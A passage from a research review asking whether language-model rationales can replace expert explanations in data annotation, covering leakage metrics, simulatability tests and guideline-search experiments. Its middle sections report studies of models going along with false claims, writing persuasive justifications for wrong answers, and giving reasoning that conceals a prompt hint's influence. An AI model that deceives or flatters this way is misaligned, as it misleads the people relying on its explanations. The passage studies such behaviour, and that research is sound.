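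The paper's own measure, RORA, uses a small model to find the words that reveal the label. It then makes copies of the rationale with those words changed to suit each possible label, and trains the evaluator to ignore such words. The human rationales scored 0.115, the bare answers 0.038 and GPT-4's rationales 0.283. But the human rationales were lists of facts with no reasoning to connect them, so these scores don't fairly compare GPT-4 with a person who set out to explain. RORA also doesn't check whether a rationale is true.

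REV has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two early language models, and found similar scores whether the final answer was right or wrong. A high score means the text supports the label, even if the label is wrong.

### When the test model bypasses the explanation

LAS, REV and RORA all train a small model to read explanations. Researchers now often prompt a general language model instead, and it may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. The classifiers were wrong on half the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

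The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and the class names. Scoring that high required them to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, though they had seen none of its predictions. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. Explanations helped most clearly with hard distinctions between emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse unaided.

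An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, so that the simulator would have to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only named the hidden class. It outscored every genuine explanation method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this label-only baseline in every test and testing more of the items the classifier gets wrong.

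If the annotator model can label most items unaided and makes little use of rationales, expert and model rationales will appear equally good because neither has much effect. A comparison therefore needs items on which at least one kind of rationale helps more than the label alone.

### Labels alone, with reasons and with wrong reasons

The most direct check is to give a system the label in every condition and vary only the reasons. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) did something close to this with a model that verifies another model's answers. When the verifier had the evidence and a candidate answer, removing an accurate rationale changed exact-match accuracy by at most one point. Rationales with factual errors had a larger effect, so the rationales did affect the verifier, but accurate ones added little to the evidence and candidate answer.

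Early training experiments suggested that the content of an explanation matters. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), a model trained on true explanations correctly answered 57% of the questions that a model trained on misleading ones got wrong. This is evidence against training on misleading explanations, but it doesn't show whether true explanations are better than none.

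Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, using tasks much closer to annotation, including stance detection and topic classification. They gave Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model, the gold labels of 34 Chinese datasets and had it write about 250,000 rationales. They then trained Qwen models of several sizes on labels alone or on labels with rationales. The table shows average scores on five tasks.

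| Model size (parameters) | Labels only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale | Label and rationale scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

The two common formats did worse than labels alone at every size. Training reduces the model's average error per word, and a rationale has many more words than a label, so the model mostly learns to write rationales. The method in the last column avoids this by computing the errors on labels and rationales separately and then adding them. That gained 3.6 points for the smallest model but less than half a point for the two larger ones.

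Making the model write a rationale before it answers can also introduce errors. Shi and colleagues examined cases where a 7-billion-parameter model failed when it reasoned first but succeeded when it answered directly. Most errors came from misreading part of the text, and few from faulty logic. A few key words would have been enough to answer, and reasoning through the whole text gave the model more chances to misread something. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* found a similar pattern in 100 cases where a model trained on rationales failed and one trained on labels succeeded. The reasoning was wrong in 75 of them, and the answer contradicted the reasoning in only two.

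The rationales helped more on tasks the models had not trained on. On Chinese linguistics, the smallest model scored 41.1 after training on rationales for other tasks, compared with 26.9 after training on labels alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 with rationales and 52.4 with labels alone. A project that keeps adding labels to its codebook might therefore benefit from rationales, at least with a small model, even if they barely improve accuracy on its current labels.

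Both conditions had the same labels, so leakage cannot explain these gains. The reasons given in the rationales may not explain them either, because any fluent text about the item might have helped. Shuffling the rationales among items with the same label could test this. For example, if the dishes item got the explanation for a boring lecture, its label would still be correct but the reasons would no longer fit.

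In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025) used rationales to improve a classifier without training it on their text. They scored each rationale on whether repeated attempts agreed, whether it matched the definition of the patent class, and whether another model rated it plausible. They gave items with low scores less weight in training. This improved macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, by up to 38.7% in relative terms. A rationale can evidently help identify items that should count for less, even if the classifier isn't trained on its reasoning.

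There is also evidence that knowing the label may change the text only a little. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) had models explain how persuasive an image was, with and without the gold label. When the model found the right label unaided, the two explanations were about 92% similar in meaning on automatic measures. However, two texts that defend the same verdict on the same image would probably score high anyway. The comparison also leaves out the items the model gets wrong, where it would not have argued for the gold label without being given it.

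### When the gold label is wrong or open to dispute

On some of those items, the model is right and the gold label is wrong, while others have no clearly right answer. When Hase and colleagues acted as simulators themselves, their answers matched only 70% of the human labels on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA, even though the questions are about everyday language. In specialist material such as clinical records, two qualified readers may well defend different labels.

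A person asked to explain a label can object to it. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022) asked its human explainers whether they agreed with the label, because hard examples are sometimes mislabelled. *EVADE* (2025) found that language models explained all or almost all of the labels they were given, whereas people explained fewer.

#### How often models go along

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested a situation much like a request for a rationale. They presented 300 false claims, each alone and then inside a routine task with a role, an output format and an instruction to avoid extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but went along with 89.6% of those same claims inside a task. This second rate was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight models.

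Each claim had up to ten task versions, and the paper reports how many tries it took to get a model to comply. If one compliant answer was enough to count, a single prompt would produce lower compliance rates. The difference between models is still large enough to matter to anyone choosing one to play the expert. The models corrected the same claims when the claims stood alone, so ignorance does not explain the compliance. Internal measurements of a smaller Qwen model also showed that the false words were just as unexpected to it in both settings.

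Models sometimes accept a false statement when asked to prove it, even though a false statement has no valid proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered competition problems so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Annotation tasks provide no such check, because someone can always say something in favour of "anger" for the dishes item.

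Newer models also seem reluctant to question a label that contradicts them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the true answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. Because the answers were correct, the models had less reason to object than a reviewer with a mislabelled item would.

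#### What the justifications look like

Some forced justifications are easy to spot because a reader can find the step where the reasoning goes wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave models a student's wrong answer and asked for the reasoning that might have produced it. In one case the model correctly worked out 18, then arbitrarily changed the calculation to reach the required 36. The paper calls this "correct-then-fudge".

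Such traces are rarer when the question is disputable. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 chains of thought in which a model followed a misleading hint. On factual questions, 34.8% of the chains reached the right conclusion and then gave the wrong answer anyway. On moral questions only 16.0% did, and in 81.6% the reasoning was flawed in a way that led to the wrong answer. Labelling emotion or hate speech also involves judgement, so a false rationale for such a label may well look consistent throughout.

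The reader also can't tell from the text where the conclusion came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which the model usually adopted and justified an answer suggested in the prompt, but its justifications almost never mentioned the suggestion's influence.

#### How convincing readers find them

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told models to convince an audience of a wrong answer. For each of 500 CommonsenseQA questions, they chose the second-best option, and crowd workers rated how convincing it was before and after reading the model's explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 on a 1-to-5 scale with GPT-4's explanations, but only by 0.06 with Claude's and 0.10 with GPT-3.5's. The size of these effects is uncertain because the average ratings before reading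 any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three groups, although the questions were the same.

The explanations often addressed a different question from the one in the task. For a pair of sentences that both said two boys were throwing pebbles into water, the correct label was "entailment", because the first sentence implies the second. GPT-4's argument for "neutral" was that the second sentence was accurate but left out details. An annotator who only half remembered the codebook could easily accept that argument.

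In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to argue for and against answers to 100 everyday questions. Arguments for a wrong answer raised human raters' average plausibility score, out of 5, by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other. The wrong answers still rated about a point below the right ones. Arguments against a right answer had a larger effect, lowering its score by 1.39 and 1.08 points respectively.

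Language models, which usually read the rationales in a simulated feedback loop, were easier to sway than humans. After reading the same arguments for wrong answers, OpenAI models raised their ratings by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice as much as humans did. Other companies' models raised theirs almost as much as OpenAI's did.

#### What a false label does to the system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from legal compliance work. Human reviewers had marked whether contract clauses broke the rules, but the software that loaded their decisions reversed some of them. A model rewriting the prompt to match the labels then deleted correct compliance rules because they disagreed with the reversed labels. A lawyer asked to explain one of the reversed decisions might have caught the error.

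Poor rationales sometimes reveal a bad label. Shi and colleagues noticed that wrong labels led to redundant and incoherent rationales, so they cleaned the labels first. Three commercial models judged each item, and people reviewed the items where most of the models disagreed with the label. But the fluent defences in Ajwani and colleagues' experiment suggest that someone reading only the rationales would miss many errors.

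Telling the model to resist false labels may not be enough. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, such instructions made models less likely to follow hints in general, but no better at telling right hints from wrong ones. A simulated expert told this might also start objecting to correct labels. Asking the model for its own label before revealing the gold one at least produces a list of disagreements, which a person then has to sort into model errors and dataset errors.

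## How model rationales compare with what people write

A model's written reasoning can be faithful and still not give the reasons an expert would. Most research on chains of thought is about faithfulness, but a researcher who needs a stand-in for an expert mainly needs the model's reasons to match the expert's.

### Faithfulness is about the model

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. The reasoning must therefore determine the answer and leave out nothing relevant from the prompt. It must also be necessary, so that altering it changes the answer. Without this last condition, a rationalisation could pass as faithful, because a text can fit an answer that the model took straight from the prompt.

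When a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, its written reasoning rarely mentions the hint. Even models trained to reason mention it less than 20% of the time, according to research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Models without reasoning training do so even less often, though *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to find the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have reached one. Labelling a sentence about dishes takes little reasoning, so the written rationale may well contribute nothing to the choice of label.

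Training can make a model's reasoning more faithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how it would answer a changed version of the question. This raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by 35 points, but the gain was only 2 points on closely related questions without hints. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Before training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

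A rationale's faithfulness to the model does not determine whether it can replace an expert's rationale, which depends on how closely its content agrees with what the expert wrote. If a model labels the dishes item "boredom" because it associates chores with boredom, and writes exactly that, the rationale is faithful. But it is a poor proxy, because the person's reason was that they hated the repetition. If the model is instead given the label and explains that washing up again and again is tedious and the writer resents it, the rationale is unfaithful because the label came from the prompt. It is still a good proxy, because it is close to what the person wrote. Someone who wants to repair the annotator model does need faithful rationales, since they have to know what caused its mistakes.

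*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two reasoning texts were still 5.6 times as similar as texts about different questions, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. This finding about faithfulness bears on whether model reasoning can substitute for expert rationales, because a reviewer's rationale should show what decided the answer, and text that can precede either answer does not. The result may overstate the problem because automatic similarity scores can miss a single "not" that reverses a text's meaning.

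### Blind ratings and word overlap

The most direct comparison is to have readers rate a mix of human and model rationales without knowing who wrote which. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) did this with Reddit posts about COVID-19 in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*. Two trained linguistics students judged how the writer of each post saw their situation, for example whether they blamed other people for it, and explained every rating. They spent about half an hour on each post. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, did the same task.

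Crowd workers then rated 108 of the students' rationales and 65 of ChatGPT's on scales from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's rationales scored higher on factuality (0.84 against 0.73) and usefulness (0.85 against 0.72). The two groups scored about the same on relevance and on whether the rationale justified the rating.

The sample favoured the models because it included only cases where ChatGPT and two other models each gave a rating within one point of a student's on a nine-point scale. ChatGPT's rationales would presumably have looked worse on items it misjudged. They were also twice as long and stayed closer to the wording of the post, which Zhan and colleagues think helped its scores. Factuality here meant that the rationale reflected what the post stated. Specialists often add something the post doesn't state, and a lay rater could mark that as an error.

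The raters also did not judge whether ChatGPT and the students had the same reasons. Researchers often try to measure this by counting shared words, but the students' own rationales show that this method can be very unreliable. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, two students explaining the same judgement about the same post scored 0.253, while rationales for the same question about different posts scored 0.261. ChatGPT's score of 0.224 against the students therefore doesn't show whether their reasons agreed.

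### Whether readers can use the reasons

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured whether rationales helped people answer questions, rather than how people rated them. Crowd workers answered a question, read a rationale from one of three models and answered again. A rationale counted as useful only if it changed the majority answer from wrong to right. On StrategyQA, 18% of rationales were useful, and people answered 35% of the questions wrong after reading them. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15% were useful and people answered 55% wrong.

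The figures are low partly because the scoring cannot count a rationale as useful when people already know the answer. The rationales corrected at least a third of people's initial wrong answers on StrategyQA and a fifth on OpenBookQA. The models were also weak, answering between 57% and 67% of StrategyQA's yes/no questions correctly, so many of their rationales supported wrong answers. Current models would surely do better.

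Joshi and colleagues found that a rationale's similarity to the human-written one was almost unrelated to its usefulness. One of their examples suggests that a rationale can be useful even when its facts are wrong. Asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but the rationale led readers to the right answer, and the paper lists it as useful.

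### What one generic rationale leaves out

How closely a model's rationale matches a person's in content also depends on which person it is compared with. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) counts two rationales as the same if they rest on the same consideration, even if the wording differs. This is a sensible test for model rationales too. The paper compares explanations from annotators who did a task once with text and once with an image. One annotator chose "contradiction" both times, first because a girl was playing and not learning a new program, then because her parents were absent from the picture. In another case the label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", although both explanations depended on whether the scene was in Colorado. The switch from text to image explains some of this, but people can clearly give the same label for different reasons.

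Annotators also have personal habits in how they reason. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had labelled the same sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither, and explained each choice. Two annotators might both notice that the sentences share words, but one considers this enough for entailment while the other chooses neither because a detail lacks support. A classifier correctly identified which of the four had written a given label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of fifty label-explanation pairs from one person, it was right 96% of the time.

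They then tested whether a model could write as a particular annotator. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was given each output and the four human answers for that item, and picked the human answer closest to the output. The table shows how often it picked the intended annotator when Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote the explanations. The second task was to judge how closely two texts paraphrase each other, and its reference answers came from four different annotators.

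| What the model had to go on | Entailment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's number only | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Fifty past examples and a written profile | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Training on the annotator's past answers | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Further training to prefer that annotator's answers to the others' | 32.8% | 56.0% |

The first row is necessarily at chance, because a number contains no information about the person. A model that always sounded like the same annotator would also match the intended one on a quarter of the items, so this result doesn't show that generic text is a fair average of the four. The entailment scores are low partly because a single explanation reveals little about the annotator, since a classifier working on groups of outputs recognised the trained model's targets with an average confidence of 0.87. Much larger models did better on several measures from prompts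 alone, but they were not consistently better at imitating individuals.

A generic rationale loses the consistency of an individual reviewer's reasoning. A real reviewer who stays neutral whenever one detail lacks support will push many corrections the same way, and a system with a memory can learn that pattern. If a model writes the feedback, the system gets the reviewer's labels paired with the model's typical reasoning. Majority-vote labels preserve even less of any one person's judgement. Chen, Hong and their co-workers used only two English tasks with four annotators each, so it is unclear how large the loss would be elsewhere, such as in a hospital's coding team.

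### How good the human standard is

Human rationales have been the standard of comparison so far, but they may not be a good one. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested crowd workers' explanations from five datasets on T5 and another small model. When T5 had trained without explanations, adding them at test time lowered its accuracy on e-SNLI from 90.7% to 67.6%. On ComVE, where the task is to find which of two sentences defies common sense, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On ECQA, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 74.6%.

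After training with explanations in its input, however, T5 did better with them on all five datasets. Accuracy on an early version of CoS-E, which other researchers had dismissed as noisy, rose from 69.5% to 87.8%. Some of these gains must come from label leakage. But the reversal on e-SNLI and ComVE suggests that the explanations contained useful information in a form T5 had not learned to process. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation was the problem, because people often explain "neutral" by what a sentence leaves out, and T5's accuracy on neutral pairs dropped the most. So a judgment of "poor quality" can reflect how well an explanation suits the model using it as much as the explanation itself.

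Crowd workers write quickly for little money. Experts have a different difficulty, which is that much skilled judgement is tacit, meaning that a person can exercise it but cannot fully put it into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced coder may recognise a case at once and work out a reason only when someone asks. Their rationale is then a post hoc explanation, like the model's, and comparing the two means comparing reconstructions. The expert still has an advantage, because they made the judgement and can test a proposed reason against other cases they remember.

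### The case that models explain experts better

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, build on Polanyi's point to argue that if experts cannot say what they know, a model might infer it from what they do. They tested this in maths tutoring, where a tutor must respond to a child's mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors at length and drawn up a three-step framework for how they decide what to say. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write competing guidance, in some conditions after being given 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies.

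Each guide was tested twice. First, GPT-4o used it to answer pupils' mistakes in new conversations. Then 456 people without maths-tutoring experience wrote answers, most of them after training with one of the guides. GPT-4o scored all answers from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows how far the novices scored below the experts' own replies, so a negative number means the novices scored higher.

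| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

This evidence is good but limited. Cho and colleagues registered the study in advance, assigned the novices at random and used conversations that GPT-4o had not seen when writing the guidance. The free-format guidance significantly outperformed the experts' framework in both tests. It also did so when Grok 4 Fast scored the results, and the finding held with two Claude models for model-written answers. A manager training newcomers could reasonably prefer this guidance to another round of interviews.

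GPT-4o's lead does not necessarily mean that it explained the experts better. Under the experts' interview framework, a tutor infers the type of error, then chooses from about ten strategies and then from about ten intentions, without being told which to pick. GPT-4o's free-format guidance consists of direct instructions, such as to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. The two therefore differ in how easy they are to follow as well as in what they contain. When GPT-4o had to keep to three steps, its lead over the experts' framework was no longer statistically significant.

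Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of answers, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 on usefulness. Compared with the experts' framework, the answers seemed clearly more caring and sounded slightly more human, but the difference in usefulness was not significant in either test. General tip sheets from two college websites led to overall scores about as good as those from GPT-4o's guidance, though the answers were less useful. Tutors are routinely trained to encourage children, so encouragement is a doubtful example of knowledge that experts cannot express.

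Finally, GPT-4o's guidance did better than the experts' framework only when the model had seen the experts' conversations. Without them, its guidance tied with theirs. With one to three conversations, the resulting answers were unstable and scored near or below the experts' own replies. A simulated reviewer typically sees one item and one label, and a label contains far less information than a tutor's whole reply. The closest equivalent in annotation would be to show a model several hundred decisions by one expert and ask it to draft a codebook. The results from Cho and colleagues give some reason to try that, but they give little reason to trust a model's account of a single decision.

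### What a high plausibility rating establishes

When experts do rate model rationales, the results are often favourable. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, five specialists judged whether 27 rationales by the model Mistral Large cited the right principles and matched how a technician would think. Most ratings were good, though the specialists noticed that the model lacked detailed operational knowledge of one type of heat exchanger. Its reasons sounded right on ordinary alarms, but it failed a separate test in which the researchers flipped the conditions in the input, because its answers did not reliably follow the change.

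A high rating shows that an expert accepts the text as an argument for that answer. This matters because a text that experts reject would be a poor substitute for their own. But accepting a reason is easier than producing one, and the expert might have written something else. The five specialists' ratings also agreed only modestly beyond chance when compared in pairs (kappa of 0.22 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), mainly because of one outlier.

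The wording of the question can make the rating even less informative. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts scored how well explanations fitted the statutes the model had predicted, so an explanation could score well even if the predicted statute was wrong. Even the lowest-rated model, Llama-3.1-70B, averaged 3.16 out of 4.

A stricter design has the expert write down their reasons first. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares models' critiques with checklists of these reasons. In one case, a user had asked about a politician supposedly hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The expert marked down one of two answers because it made an unsupported claim, failed to correct the false premise and digressed into metaphorical hypnosis. DeepSeek-R1's critique praised the speculation and defended the metaphor, whereas GPT-5's identified the factual problems. The checklist allows a direct measure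 of agreement in content, including reasons the model missed, which someone reading only the model's text may not think of.

Using another model as the rater saves money but changes what the rating covers. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, GPT-6 Astra checked whether rationales were grounded in the image at about a thirty-fifth of the cost of human raters, and people accepted 238 of the 247 rationales it had accepted. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) had older models judge whether extracted passages explained human-rights rulings. The models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, on only 30 documents, and often disagreed with one another about the same document. Newer models may agree with experts more often, but checking that a reason has support in the item is still simpler than checking that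 it would satisfy a specialist.

### Models against specialists

A model that often gets the specialist's label wrong is unlikely to reproduce the specialist's reasons. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the original guidelines on 200 items from each of five datasets labelled by experts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best accuracy among four general models ranged from 47.5% on one legal dataset to 86.5% on the other. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered each model's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and models trained to reason were rarely significantly better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines. If so, more reasoning would build on the same misreading, and giving the model the gold label would correct its answer without correcting the misreading.

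Those models are now several generations old. *Xpertbench* (2026) scored newer ones on professional tasks against detailed criteria, which test more of the reasoning than a label does. Claude Opus 4.6 led in law with 65.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance but only 42.8% in science and engineering, so a model's success in one field doesn't reliably predict its success in another.

The strongest result for models comes from biomedicine. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used 24 research papers on whether a virus contributes to breast cancer. Three experts per paper answered a long questionnaire without seeing any model output. The researchers then added a model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement in the group fell. Agreement did not fall significantly with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The Gemini models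 too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe. The models were still weak at judging methods and spotting contradictions.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half of the new average is still agreement between experts. If the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the model 60% of the time, the group's average would fall only to 70%. The experts also disagreed among themselves. At least two of the three chose the same option on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers set alpha aside because a single differing answer changed it so much. GPT-5 could apparently pass as another member of such a panel, but that is easier than giving the same reasons as the particular specialist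 whose feedback a system has to learn from.

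## Experiments that put human and model explanations through the same pipeline

In a swap experiment, researchers run the same system twice, once with explanations from people and once with explanations from a model, and compare the scores. They can then test whether the two sets of explanations have the same effect without judging the reasoning in either.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, in programming rather than annotation. GPT-4 repaired faulty programs using either its own comments on what was wrong or comments from human programmers. Repairs succeeded 1.58 times as often with the human comments, and the relative gap grew on harder problems. Accuracy was probably the main reason, since 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments were inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two of the human comments contained code or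 pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying solutions. Current models would comment far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the experiment shows that swapping human comments for a model's can reveal a difference when the system depends on what the comments say.

Swap experiments in annotation have mostly found little or no difference.

### The search for guidelines in iPOE

iPOE is the fullest of these experiments and the source of the two explanations of the dishes item. Li and colleagues designed it to write a codebook automatically and to show which rules improved the labels. A language model first reads training items, each with its gold label and an explanation, and writes a rule for each item. These rules form a pool. The search then builds an initially empty guideline set G and appends it to a short task instruction P.

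In each round, the program draws a few rules from the pool and tries five changes to G. It can add the new rules, remove some old ones, replace old rules with new ones, merge rules that share a label, or shuffle the order. The annotator model labels the training items with each changed version G′, and the program keeps a change only if

F(P + G′) > F(P + G)

where F is the macro-F1 score on the training items. The search lasts 500 rounds for the two smaller annotator models and 300 for the largest. Li and colleagues then choose the prompt with the best score on separate validation items and report its score on the test items.

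The experiments ran the search with human explanations and with model explanations on all four datasets, using three annotator models. They also tested a variant called label control, in which each draw contains rules for every label. Each cell below gives the F1 score with human explanations, then the score with model explanations. The random guidelines are drawn from the pool without any search and contain as many rules as the task has labels.

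| Dataset and annotator model | No guidelines | Random guidelines | Optimised | Optimised with label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowd-enVent, Qwen3-4B | 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| crowd-enVent, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| crowd-enVent, Qwen3-30B | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| HealthFC, Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
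| HealthFC, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.78 |
| HealthFC, Qwen3-30B | 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| HealthVer, Qwen3-4B | 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| HealthVer, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| HealthVer, Qwen3-30B | 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| HateXplain, Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
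| HateXplain, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| HateXplain, Qwen3-30B | 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

For HateXplain, both the human and model explanations in the table are highlighted words. When the model wrote sentences instead, the optimised scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.56.

Li and colleagues conclude that model explanations can replace human ones in their method, iPOE, and the averages support this. Without label control, the mean over the twelve rows rises from 0.46 with no guidelines to about 0.62 with guidelines from either human or model explanations. Someone without human explanations can reasonably use a model's when applying iPOE to similar tasks.

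#### How much the close scores prove

HealthFC looks like an exception only without label control. In that setting, human explanations lead for all three annotator models, by as much as five points. With label control, the model's explanations lead for all three. A consistent human lead would matter, because one would expect expertise to count on health claims. The test set also has only 75 items, so a five-point gap is about four items.

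Li and colleagues ran each search only once because of the computing time required, nearly 16,000 GPU hours for the whole study, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if the search drew its rules in a different order. The variation may be large. With the same human explanations, switching on label control, a detail of the sampling, lowered Llama's score on HealthFC from 0.84 to 0.76, which is a bigger change than any gap between human and model explanations after optimisation.

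HealthVer has no human explanations, so its "human" guidelines came from HealthFC, which covers other health claims. The model's explanations were about HealthVer's own training items, which concern COVID-19. Guidelines from the model's explanations lead by two to four points without label control, but the two sources differ in subject as well as author, so the HealthVer rows don't test the effect of replacing human explanations with model ones. The HealthFC guidelines did surprisingly well, raising Llama's score from 0.41 to 0.60, close to the 0.63 it reached with guidelines about COVID-19. If the search can do nearly as well with explanations of other claims from another dataset, it probably doesn't depend much on the content of any one explanation.

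The random guidelines support the same conclusion. Before optimisation, the scores for the two sources differ by about eight points on average, and afterwards by about two. On HealthFC, random rules from human explanations lowered Llama's score to 0.38, whereas rules from model explanations raised it to 0.63. After the search, the rules from human explanations scored higher, 0.84 to 0.79. The random scores don't show that either source is better, since each leads in five rows and they tie in two. Each score also depends on a small sample of rules, only three for HealthFC, so luck explains some of the gaps. But the smaller gap after optimisation is what one would expect if the search compensates for poor initial rules. It tests up to 2,500 versions of the guidelines against the gold labels, so it can discard bad rules from either source and keep the few that help.

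Rewriting also makes the human and model explanations harder to tell apart. The rule drawn from the person's explanation of the dishes item already contained a point the person never made, and a language model could write a passable rule from the text and label alone. Merging, the most common edit the search kept, has a language model rewrite the rules again.

One printed search history, for HealthVer with model explanations, shows how narrow the surviving rules can be. By round 34, the search had merged its rules into one long paragraph on when evidence supports a claim. In round 43, it replaced that paragraph with a single rule about whether face masks protect against COVID-19. By round 316, it had added three more rules, about ibuprofen, mental-health surveys and the virus's animal origin. A medical fact-checker probably wouldn't consider these four rules a codebook. They may help mostly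 by showing the annotator model how strictly to compare a claim with its evidence, which rules about many other claims could also do.

A run with explanations shuffled among items, or with no explanations at all, would show how much of the gain depends on them. Without such a run, the results support only the claim that the method as a whole reaches similar scores with human or model explanations. They don't show that the explanations are equally good, and they are weak evidence about systems that store an expert's comments unedited.

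### Health claims and everyday sentences with the explanation attached

The source of the explanation can matter more when there is no search in between. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, trained four small classifiers on items that were each paired with an explanation. They used all 750 HealthFC claims and 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, wrote the model explanations.

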